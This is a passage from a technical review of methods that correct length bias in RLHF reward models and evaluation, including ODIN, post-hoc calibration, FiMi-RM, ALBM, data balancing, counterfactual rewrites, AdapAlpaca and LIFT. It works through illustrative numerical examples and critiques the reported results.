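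Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with many settings and compared the best policies at each average response length. GPT-4 judged the responses to 300 prompts. Among policies averaging at least 210 tokens, those trained with ODIN did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs were tuned more extensively and could also use a length penalty or clip the reward. Eight college students compared policies of similar average length and also preferred ODIN's, by a wider margin at greater lengths. Because the lengths were matched, a preference for long or short answers is unlikely to have decided these comparisons. ODIN has since become a common baseline, including for Cai and colleagues' response-conditioned reward model.

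### Post-hoc calibration

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues correct the scores of a reward model that somebody has already trained. They write each score as a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|)

They then assume that for any two lengths, the expected difference in true reward between responses of those lengths is zero. If so, any difference between the average scores at two lengths must come from the bias. With m(ℓ) as the average score of responses of length ℓ, the calibrated score is

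r(x, y) − m(|y|)

Few responses in a batch have exactly the same length, so the average at each length has to include responses of similar length. The researchers use locally weighted regression. For each length, the procedure takes a fixed fraction of the responses, those nearest in length, and gives each the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. A response halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way gets 0.02. The procedure fits a straight line with these weights, and the line's value at that length is the estimate of m. It then reduces the weight of responses whose scores are far from the fitted curve and repeats the fit, so that a few odd scores don't distort it.

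Suppose a large batch has produced the averages in the fourth column below, and a reward model scores four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Words | Score | Average score at that length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 200 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 300 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 400 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Calibration moves the top rank from the longest response to the shortest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring D to A falls from 83% to 43%. The penalty for an extra 100 words depends on the response's starting length. It is a full point for going from 100 to 200 words, but only 0.3 for going from 300 to 400.

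Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs. The score rose by about 2.9 points on average, or by 3.11 when they first subtracted a fixed penalty for each character. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. But the preferred response in RewardBench is more often the shorter one. Huang and colleagues point out that always picking the shorter response gives 60% accuracy overall and 90% on the "Chat Hard" subset. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated curve, which leaves most reward models giving higher rewards to shorter responses. Some of the gain therefore comes from matching the benchmark's length pattern, and the gain would shrink or reverse on data where the longer response was more often preferred.

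The training results don't depend on that pattern. The researchers took responses that the models to be trained had generated for an earlier study, five for each of about 60,000 prompts. They used the calibrated scores to pick the best and worst response to each prompt, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. Across two reward models, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B rose from about 41% to 51%, and that of Gemma-2-9B from 63% to 70%. Llama's responses shrank from about 2,400 characters to 1,860. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character produced much of the same improvement, reaching 48.4% in one Llama configuration, against 50.5% with calibration. But calibration adapts better because it adjusts to each reward model's scale, whereas the same fixed penalty had almost no effect with reward models whose scores were large.

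### FiMi-RM

A reward model that has learned length bias may have learned other features less well, and subtracting a curve afterwards can't fix that. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) describes FiMi-RM, which makes the curve part of training instead. Training has three stages.

1. For 480 of the 938 training steps, the reward model learns from the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and acquires the usual length bias.
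2. For 240 steps, the reward model stays fixed while a tiny network f, with about 6,400 parameters, learns to predict its scores from the token count alone. The loss is −|ρ(r, f(|y|))|.
3. For the last 218 steps, the two networks take turns, eight steps at a time. The small one keeps updating its curve, and the reward model minimises |ρ(r, f(|y|))| + L_BT, where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The second stage looks for the function f of length that is most correlated with the score. Up to scale and a constant, this is the average score at each length, the same curve m that post-hoc calibration estimates. The square of their maximum correlation is Var(m(|y|))/Var(r), the share of the variation in scores that length can predict. Pushing this share to zero in the third stage flattens the whole curve. If f could only be a straight line, its correlation with the score would equal the score's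 correlation with length, apart from the sign, and the penalty would reduce to ODIN's penalty on the quality head.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and tested on about 5,000. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs.

| Base model and method | All pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
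| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

With Gemma, the gap between the two kinds of pair fell from 33 points to less than 3, and overall accuracy rose slightly. With Qwen, the gap fell from 24 points to 8, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

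The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of eight drafts. Qwen's length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 68.3% with the ordinary reward model, 71.4% with ODIN and 72.6% with FiMi-RM. Gemma's win rates were 62.9%, 63.5% and 66.7%. When the researchers used the reward models to relabel preference pairs for DPO, FiMi-RM again gave the highest length-controlled win rates, and models trained on its labels wrote responses about 30% shorter than models trained on the ordinary reward model's labels did.

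The curve that the small network learned rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight decline in some cases. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that a linear correction is too crude, but their ablation supports that claim only weakly. Replacing the small network with a straight line lowered the length-controlled win rate from 72.6% to 71.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 805 test instructions. A polynomial did much worse, at 67.1%, so a more flexible curve is not always better.

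### ALBM

All three corrections treat a given length in the same way whatever the prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a request for a detailed explanation and a narrow factual question call for answers of different lengths. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, a prompt analyser p(x) that reads only the prompt. The final score is

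r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + p(x)·r_L(x, y)

The length head stays in use, and the analyser sets its weight, p(x). Suppose a long response scores 1.0 higher than a short one on the length head and 0.4 lower on the quality head. Its combined score is then 0.4 higher if p(x) = 0.8, but 0.3 lower if p(x) = 0.1. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on this combined score, ODIN's length and orthogonality losses, and a Bradley-Terry loss on each head, so that each has to predict preferences by itself.

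The main experiments used Vicuna-7B and WebGPT. The baselines were an ordinary reward model, one trained on data balanced by length, and ODIN.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, chosen longer | Errors, chosen shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
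| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call pairs "length-sensitive" if the chosen response is longer and "length-neutral" if it is shorter. They conclude from the error rates on the length-sensitive pairs that uniform removal harms prompts for which length matters. But the labels are based on which response was chosen, not on what the prompt asked for. A reward model that ignored length would make errors at about the same rate in both groups, so removing the bias by any method would cause some increase in errors on the length-sensitive pairs.

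The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence, because it shows that ODIN discarded information that helps predict annotators' choices. As before, the labels can't show whether that information reflected the value of detailed answers or the annotators' bias towards length.

Reinforcement learning gives a more direct test, because the policies write new responses and the grouping then works as a rough label for the prompts. GPT-4o compared each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model. ODIN's policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40% on the length-sensitive data, and won 30% and lost 22% on the length-neutral data. ALBM's policy won more often than it lost on both, by 40% to 30% on the length-sensitive data and 34% to 26% on the length-neutral data. Its responses averaged 228 tokens, against 261 for the ordinary policy, so a judge biased towards longer responses would have favoured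 the ordinary policy. The same bias would have favoured ALBM over ODIN, whose responses averaged only 206 tokens, so the comparison between those two is less reliable.

Bu and colleagues also checked whether ALBM's use of length varies sensibly with the subject. They took four categories (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice) from SHP, a dataset of human preferences. In each, they lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured the difference in the reward model's accuracy between the two cases. Across the categories, ALBM's sensitivity to length followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than ODIN's did. However, four categories is a small sample, and the correlation in human ratings again includes any bias the raters have.

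ALBM was more accurate than ODIN and the length-balanced model in every other reported test, but it did not always match the ordinary reward model. On technical questions from Stack, its accuracy was 59.1%, against 60.7% for the ordinary model. With Llama-3-8B as the base, it was 63.3% against 64.5%. The prompt analyser's only information about how long a good answer should be comes from the preference labels, so if annotators reward padding on certain kinds of prompt, it will learn to give length a high weight there.

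### Zero correlation and independence

All four methods measure length dependence with a correlation or an average. Independence is a much stronger condition because it requires the score's whole distribution to be the same at every length.

A reward model's scores can depend on length even when their correlation with length is zero. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 words score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, but the model always prefers the medium response. Chen, Zhu and colleagues observed that ODIN also removed the rank correlations with length, which can detect curved trends, and took this as a sign that it does more than a linear penalty. But rank correlations only detect trends that keep going in one direction, so they are also zero in this example. The pattern may occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that, when picking from eight drafts, ODIN had moved away from very long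 responses mainly towards medium ones.

Post-hoc calibration and FiMi-RM can catch this case because they estimate the average score at every length and flatten it. But scores can still depend on length when their average does not. Suppose short responses always score 0, while long ones score 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is zero at both lengths, so neither method changes the scores. If a developer picks the best of eight drafts, four short and four long, a long one wins unless all four long drafts score −1. That happens one time in sixteen, so the policy returns a long response about 94% of the time.

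Computing the correlation across responses to different prompts causes a more serious problem. In the table below, the second prompt calls for longer answers than the first.

| Prompt | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.5 |

The longer response scores a full point higher on both prompts. But the correlation between score and length across all four responses is zero, because the scores for the second prompt are lower overall. Lowering every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model can therefore avoid a penalty on the pooled correlation by giving lower scores to all responses on prompts that tend to get long answers, while keeping its full preference for length within each pair.

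ODIN is susceptible to this problem because its training loss computes the correlation with length separately for the chosen and rejected responses in a batch, so the two responses in a pair never enter the same correlation. Annotators chose the longer response in 66% of the OpenAssistant test pairs. Together with the accuracies reported for ODIN, this implies that its quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The quality head therefore kept most of the preference for longer responses, even though the correlation was near zero.

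The result depends on the data. On WebGPT, the same calculation suggests that ODIN scored the longer response higher in slightly under half of the pairs. ALBM did so in about 60%, although its pooled correlation was even closer to zero than ODIN's. Post-hoc calibration has a similar weakness because it estimates one curve from all prompts together. When Fein and colleagues tested it, some dependence on length remained among responses to the same prompt.

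One fix is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before measuring how score and length are related. In the four-response example, this changes the correlation from zero to one. *Reward Bias Substitution* includes such a centred measure, on the grounds that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes the usual measure of length dependence but does not affect the policy that training produces.

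### Quality that comes with length

Even a perfect estimate of the length curve would not solve the remaining problem. Suppose the score is quality plus bias, r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(|y|). The average score at length ℓ is then

m(ℓ) = E[q | ℓ] + b(ℓ)

and subtracting it leaves

r(x, y) − m(|y|) = q(x, y) − E[q | |y|]

Calibration removes the length bias, but it also removes the average quality of responses at each length. The calibrated score therefore measures only how good a response is compared with others of the same length. If longer responses in the batch really are better on average, they get no credit for it. Huang and colleagues therefore have to assume that expected quality is the same at every length. They note that this assumption can fail for particular groups of prompts, such as those that ask for concise answers.

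In the earlier example with four scored responses, suppose that half of the rise in average score comes from useful information and half from bias. The developer should then subtract only half of the fourth column. Response A gets 1.0, B 1.1, C 1.7 and D 1.65, so C ranks first and A last, whereas subtracting the whole curve put A first. Huang and colleagues include a constant that multiplies the curve before subtraction. Choosing this constant requires knowing how much of the curve is bias, which can't be determined from the scores, so the developer must again set the length penalty by hand, as in R-DPO.

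When an independent measure of quality exists, it can separate the effects of length and quality on the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this for tasks where a response is either correct or incorrect. It estimates how score varies with length separately for correct and incorrect responses, then subtracts each class's trend from its scores. Separate fits preserve the score difference between the classes, part of which a single curve fitted to all responses would absorb if incorrect responses tended to be longer.

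Even there, the length of the policy's responses depended on the strength of the correction. The uncorrected score favoured short responses, and training on it shortened them by 35%. Two intermediate corrections changed length by −4% and +13%, and the full correction increased it by 34%. Most preference data has no correctness label to hold fixed, so a developer who wants to separate length from content has to find or create pairs of responses in which one varies without the other.

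## Comparing responses matched in length or in content

If two responses have the same length, length cannot explain why a rater prefers one of them. Suppose again that the score is quality plus a length bias, r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(|y|). When |y_c| = |y_r|, the difference is

r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = q(x, y_c) − q(x, y_r)

Comparing responses of the same length is the most literal way to condition on length. The length bias cancels whatever its shape, so this method doesn't require estimating how the bias varies with length or assuming that quality is unrelated to length.

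The same cancellation limits what a reward model can learn from pairs matched in length. Adding any function of length to the score leaves the loss on these pairs unchanged, just as adding a function of the prompt does. Such pairs don't train a new reward model to favour long responses, but they also don't directly correct a model that already does.

### Balancing the training data by length

Strict matching usually leaves little data, because few pairs have equal lengths. Balancing is a looser alternative that allows pairs of unequal length but discards some of them until the longer and the shorter response win equally often at each length difference. The table shows the effect on 100 invented pairs, sorted into bins ten tokens wide.

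| Length gap in tokens | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | Pairs kept | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 16 | 14 | 28 | 2 |
| 11–20 | 15 | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| 21–30 | 15 | 9 | 18 | 6 |
| 31–40 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

Keeping only the top row, which is close to strict matching, would leave 30 pairs, while balancing leaves 80. Balancing always discards at least as many pairs as the difference between the two column totals. Given how often the longer response won in each of their three datasets, Singhal and colleagues must have discarded at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in Stack and 26% in RLCD when they balanced the data.

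Discarding pairs also shifts the preference rates in the remaining data. In the 31–40 bin, balancing keeps 5 of the 14 pairs in which the longer response won, which multiplies the odds in its favour by 5/14. If raters choose one longer response 90% of the time because it contains a necessary step, that rate falls to 76% in the balanced data. If they choose another longer response 60% of the time, the rate falls to 35%, and the reward model learns the opposite of what raters preferred. For every pair in the bin, balancing subtracts log(14/5), or about 1.03, from the log-odds that the longer response wins. It therefore acts much like R-DPO's length penalty, except that the data determine the size of the penalty. Both methods penalise useful information as much as padding of the same length.

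Singhal and colleagues compared balancing with another change to the data, random pairing, which adds pairs where a response to the prompt is preferred to a response taken from a different prompt. The correlation in the table is between reward and length across eight new responses to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
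|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing worked best on Stack, the dataset of technical questions. The policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 at the start of training, and won 57% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. On RLCD, the balanced model's policy won only 44%. Random pairing doesn't directly change the lengths. It never lowered accuracy, but it left much of the correlation with length in place.

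One likely reason that length bias survived on RLCD is that confident predictions tend to follow length. Another is that balancing only makes the length gap useless as a predictor on its own. The reward model can still learn to reward features such as added detail, which tend to come with length in newly written responses. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore reflect quality.

### Counterfactual pairs

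A developer can also create new pairs instead of discarding existing ones. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025, appeared at AAAI 2026), Kim, Oh and Lee used GPT-4o-mini to write counterfactual responses, which are versions of an existing response with either its length or its content changed.

The researchers started from about 699,000 preference pairs and sorted response lengths into five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. They treated responses in the same bin as equally long. They kept pairs in which the preferred response was longer and fell in a different bin, dropped those with the most extreme length gaps, and sampled 50,000 of the remaining 225,358.

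Call the longer response A and the shorter one B. GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of variant:

- A-short keeps A's meaning but has B's length. The model removed filler and repetition, paraphrased, or changed the format. It could also lengthen B to match A by the reverse edits.
- A-altered keeps A's length but changes its content. The model removed details, added examples, substituted facts, or turned figurative expressions into literal ones.

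This produced about 474,000 variants with the content held fixed and 471,000 with the length held fixed.

The researchers used the first kind of variant to diagnose length bias. They scored A, B and A-short with a reference reward model. When A scored higher than B but A-short scored lower than B, they recorded a flip and attributed the original preference to length. They classed a pair as biased when more than half of its variants caused a flip, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). For most pairs, either almost none or almost all of the variants caused a flip.

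For the biased pairs, the researchers trained new reward models to prefer B to A-short and A to A-altered, using 412,286 comparisons in total. The responses in each of these pairs are roughly equal in length. A and A-short differ in length but not in content, so neither should be preferred, and the researchers exclude ties from training. Kim and colleagues removed the original labels and used the reference model to label the pairs instead, so the labels don't come directly from people. They identify this model as OpenLLaMA-3B, which elsewhere in the paper is a base language model without preference training, and they don't explain how it was trained to score responses.

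Training used a margin loss in place of the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = max(0, 0.5 − r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))

The loss reaches zero once the chosen response leads by half a point. An invented example shows what this can leave unchanged.

| Response | Tokens | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A-altered | 250 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 120 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
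| A-short | 120 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Before training, B leads A-short by 0.3 and A leads A-altered by 0.1, so the two losses are 0.2 and 0.4. After training, both leads are 0.5 and both losses are zero. But A still scores 0.8 more than A-short, which has the same content, and still scores more than B. Kim and colleagues argue that repeated training on length-matched pairs gradually weakens the influence of length. That may happen if training overwrites features the model no longer needs, but the loss doesn't require it.

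### What the counterfactual pairs changed

The baselines were an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B and a version of ODIN that the researchers retrained on the same base. They tested all the models on both versions of RewardBench and on a set of Chatbot Arena votes in which the preferred response was at least two length bins shorter.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Arena, shorter response preferred |
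|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |
| Existing model, small adapter trained | 49.7% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| Existing model, fully retrained | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |

The existing model's errors on the Arena votes show a clear length bias. Full retraining removed this bias, while training only a small adapter, with the original weights fixed, had no effect on it. However, the debiased models perform at about chance on the Arena votes and on RewardBench, as would a model that ignored both length and content. Full retraining also lowered accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions from 71.8% to 49.1%. The existing model's published average of 25.0% on RewardBench 2 appears to be a mistake, since its five category scores average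 29.3%, which would be the highest in the column.

The best evidence that the new models learned something about content comes from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, where the fully retrained model chose the right response out of four 46.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the existing model. A gain there is plausible because many of the A-altered responses contain changed facts.

The policies trained by PPO did better than one would expect from these accuracies. Kim and colleagues compared them with LLaMA-2-7B-chat on the AlpacaEval instructions. The two policies trained with the new reward models had length-controlled win rates of 36.1% and 37.2%, against 19.0% for the policy trained with the existing reward model and 12.2% for ODIN's. Their raw win rates, 30.7% and 32.6%, were also higher than the existing reward model's policy achieved (28.5%), and their responses were about half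 as long. They still led that policy when the comparison was with two newer Llama models, although the win rates were much lower. The comparison with ODIN is less reliable because its policy was trained with different software and settings.

If a reward model's scores did not depend on length, training on them would not directly push the policy to halve its responses. So the new models may give higher scores to short responses, or to some feature that goes with them. The bins are wide enough to allow this, since they treat responses of 100 and 200 tokens as equal in length.

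### AdapAlpaca

Matching is simpler in evaluation, where the aim is only to compare responses, not to change a model's scores. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five baseline responses to each instruction instead of one. GPT-4 wrote one baseline for each length range: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares a 270-word response, for example, with the baseline in the 200–400 range. Unlike the length-controlled win rate, this requires no regression to predict the verdict at equal length.

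The method follows from their split of response quality into desirability and information mass, which they write as

Q(y|x) ∝ D(y|x) + H(y|x)

Desirability, D, is the probability that the annotator accepts the response, and information mass, H, is a conditional entropy. In a test of desirability, GPT-4 wrote biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic responses with about the same entropy as its ordinary ones, and the win rates of these responses fell well below 50%. Logical responses did better than ordinary ones. A prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary responses to 70.2%.

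These experiments show that both kinds of change matter, but not that quality is their sum. A probability and an entropy have different units, and the formula has no weights for combining them. Responses matched by length can still differ in how much information they contain, so a dense 300-word response can, and should, beat a padded one of the same length.

Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to study how much of DPO's apparent improvement comes from length. They tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO.

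| Model size | Mean words, before and after DPO | Gain in win rate, AlpacaEval | Gain in win rate, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204, 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 193, 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 184, 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained when the responses were matched by length. This estimate is rough because each length interval has a different baseline. Baseline responses of up to 200 words won 20.7% of comparisons against GPT-4's ordinary responses, and those of 200–400 words won 47.3%. A model whose responses grow from 190 to 210 words is therefore compared with a much stronger baseline.

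To check the judge, 25 people who work on or research language models compared the same responses. The table gives the results for GPT-4 writing in three styles.

| Style | People, AlpacaEval | People, AdapAlpaca | GPT-4 judge, AdapAlpaca | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

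On AdapAlpaca, the judge's win rate was within about one point of the human win rate for every style, and results for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B were similar. Hu and colleagues also criticise the length-controlled win rate because it differs from the human verdicts on AlpacaEval by up to 24 points. But those verdicts compare responses of unequal length, while the metric estimates the result at equal length, so the human verdicts on AdapAlpaca are a fairer standard. The length-controlled win rate differs from these by less than 10 points for GPT-4, but it is still about 18 points higher for concise responses from Llama 3 70B and 22 points higher for those from Qwen1.5 72B.

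### When a rewrite changes more than length

A language model asked to change a response's length may also change its content or style. In the earlier router example, the longer response might include a step that the shorter one omits. If GPT-4o-mini drops that step to shorten A, the reward model correctly scores A above B and B above A-short. Kim and colleagues' test would still count this as length bias. The training label would remain correct, since A-short is worse than B, but their estimate that 47% of pairs are biased would be too high.

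The variants with altered content have the opposite problem, because the method labels every one of them as worse than the original. In one published example, the "elaboration" variant of a reply about a singer's albums adds the names of two hit songs. This arguably improves the reply, but the method still trains the reward model to prefer the original.

To check the rewrites, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise whether two responses have the same content, and discarded the variants that failed. But they trained it on the same rewrites, labelling each by the instruction GPT-4o-mini had been given. If shortening regularly removed a detail, the classifier would learn that responses with and without that detail have the same content. The classifier rejected less than 1% of the variants, and they report no check by human readers.

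A reward model could also get about half of the training comparisons right just by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. These are the comparisons between A and A-altered, in which the chosen response is always an original and the rejected one is GPT-4o-mini's rewrite. Rewriting both responses would remove this clue. Reber and colleagues' RATE does this when measuring how an attribute affects a reward model's scores, by rewriting each response twice and comparing the two rewrites.

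AdapAlpaca has GPT-4 write a new response for each length interval instead of rewriting an existing one, but the new responses may not be equally good. Hu and colleagues checked the responses' vocabulary, entropy and win rates, and acknowledge that fitting a response to a given length may alter its meaning or quality. Their results support this concern. The win rate against GPT-4's ordinary responses rose to 71.2% for the 600–800 interval, then fell to 67.0% for the longest responses. Even the length-controlled win rate ranged from 36.2% to 54.3% across the five intervals. Cai and colleagues also use rewrites in one of their test sets, but their training method avoids the problem by varying the prompt and leaving the response unchanged.

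## Stating the attribute in the prompt: LIFT and preference feature preservation

A developer can change which of two responses is better, without rewriting either, by adding a length limit to the prompt. LIFT, the best-known method of this kind, taught language models to follow such limits. When Cai and colleagues trained reward models on data in the same format, the models learned to apply the limits but mostly got no better at judging quality.

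### How LIFT builds its pairs

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* introduces length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). It criticizes corrections such as R-DPO's penalty for assuming a single best length for each request. The paper argues that the right length depends on context, such as whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop, so the prompt should state it.

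LIFT starts from ordinary preference pairs and drops those whose responses differ by fewer than ten words. It makes two new pairs from each remaining pair by placing a length limit before the request, such as "Answer the following instruction using 140 words or less". In one new pair, the limit is ten words above the length of the longer response. Both responses meet it, so LIFT keeps the original preference. In the other, LIFT draws the limit at random between the two lengths. Only the shorter response meets it, so LIFT labels that response as preferred, even if annotators preferred the longer one.

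Suppose the chosen response has 180 words and the rejected one has 100, and a reward model scores them 2 and 1 regardless of the prompt.

| Prompt | Response that should win | Its lead in score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Chosen, 180 words | 1 | 0.31 |
| Limit of 190 words | Chosen, 180 words | 1 | 0.31 |
| Limit of 140 words | Rejected, 100 words | −1 | 1.31 |

A reward model that ignored the limit could not fit all three labels, because the longer response wins only two of the three comparisons. The best it could do is score the longer response higher by a fixed log 2, or about 0.69. To do better, the model has to lower the longer response's score when the limit is 140 words. If annotators had preferred the 100-word response, it would win under all three prompts.

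The researchers applied this procedure to 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant. After filtering, the chosen response was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, which gave 5,954 pairs with limits. By the rule above, 1,894 of these are reversals, although the paper reports 1,083. All the limits are upper limits, and the shorter response is preferred in 68% of the pairs with limits. The researchers then trained language models with DPO on both the original and new pairs and called the result LIFT-DPO.

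### Early results on following limits

For their main test, the researchers added a length limit to 802 AlpacaEval instructions. They set each limit to the length of the shortest response from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and used that response as the baseline. A response over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, GPT-4 compares it with the baseline without seeing the limit. Leading models of the time often exceeded the limit, including the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (49.3% of the time) and Claude 3 Opus (37.0%).

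In the table, the fourth column is the win rate divided by the share of responses within the limit.

| Model and training | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 216 |
| Llama 2 70B, R-DPO (α = 0.1) | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% | 178 |
| Llama 2 70B, LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 151 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 202 |
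| Llama 3 8B, LIFT-DPO | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 153 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27.0% | 143 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, LIFT-DPO | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% | 161 |

After LIFT, the two base models exceeded the length limit far less often, and their win rates more than doubled. But the win rate among responses within the limit barely changed, so nearly all of the gain came from staying within the limit. This comparison is rough because different models stayed within the limit on different instructions.

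LIFT-DPO also worked with much tighter limits. When the researchers cut every limit in steps to a tenth of its original value, the violation rate for Llama 2 70B stayed below 10% with LIFT-DPO but rose to almost 100% with ordinary DPO. R-DPO's violation rate rose much as ordinary DPO's did, because a fixed penalty shortens responses in general and can't match them to a stated length. According to the November 2025 version of the paper, LIFT-DPO also broke fewer word and sentence limits in IFEval, a benchmark whose limits are worded in many different ways.

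Learning to obey length limits did not reliably shorten a model's responses to prompts without a limit. On these prompts, average length fell from 188 to 158 words for Llama 3 8B but rose from 218 to 242 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), published after LIFT, found that language models still struggled with explicit length instructions, especially requests for very long texts, although reasoning models did best.

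### LIFT-plus: limits for reward models

Cai and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had learned explicit length limits would also lose its length bias. They added lower limits ("or more") to LIFT and called the result LIFT-plus. They trained reward models on the original pairs plus one of three sets of new pairs. In every new pair, exactly one response meets the limit.

- Reversed order: only the rejected response meets the limit, so it now wins. For the earlier pair of 180 and 100 words, the limit could be "140 words or less".
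- Kept order: only the chosen response meets the limit, so it still wins. Here the limit could be "140 words or more".
- Emptied prompt: the order is kept, but the words "empty prompt" replace the request, leaving only the limit to follow.

They used a quality test and a length test. For the quality test, GPT-4o rewrote the held-out responses so that each pair appeared once with the rejected response longer and once with it shorter. Favouring length therefore gains nothing overall. The length test is the one described earlier, where the responses are equivalent but only one meets a stated limit. Each cell below gives accuracy on quality, then on length.

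| Base model | Ordinary | Reversed order | Kept order | Emptied prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1%, 52.4% | 58.8%, 85.6% | 59.4%, 87.8% | 58.3%, 89.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8%, 51.8% | 60.1%, 86.5% | 63.2%, 85.2% | 61.0%, 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0%, 51.9% | 51.3%, 91.3% | 57.7%, 88.1% | 50.3%, 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6%, 49.0% | 60.1%, 95.2% | 56.7%, 92.3% | 58.0%, 90.7% |

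Accuracy on length rose from chance to between 85% and 95%, while accuracy on quality mostly stayed close to that of the ordinary reward model. Judging by the published percentages, the quality test probably had 300 to 400 pairs, so differences of two or three points mean little. The clear losses were on Llama-3.1-8B-Base, where two of the three variants fell almost to chance. All three variants of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better than its ordinary reward model, which is hard to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' general conclusion that limits are learned at the expense of quality. It is safer to conclude that the limits did not consistently improve accuracy on quality and sometimes reduced it severely.

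The length scores also overstate what the reward models learned. When only one response meets an upper limit, it is always the shorter one, and with a lower limit it is always the longer one. A model could therefore get every pair right by using only the word "less" or "more" and not the number.

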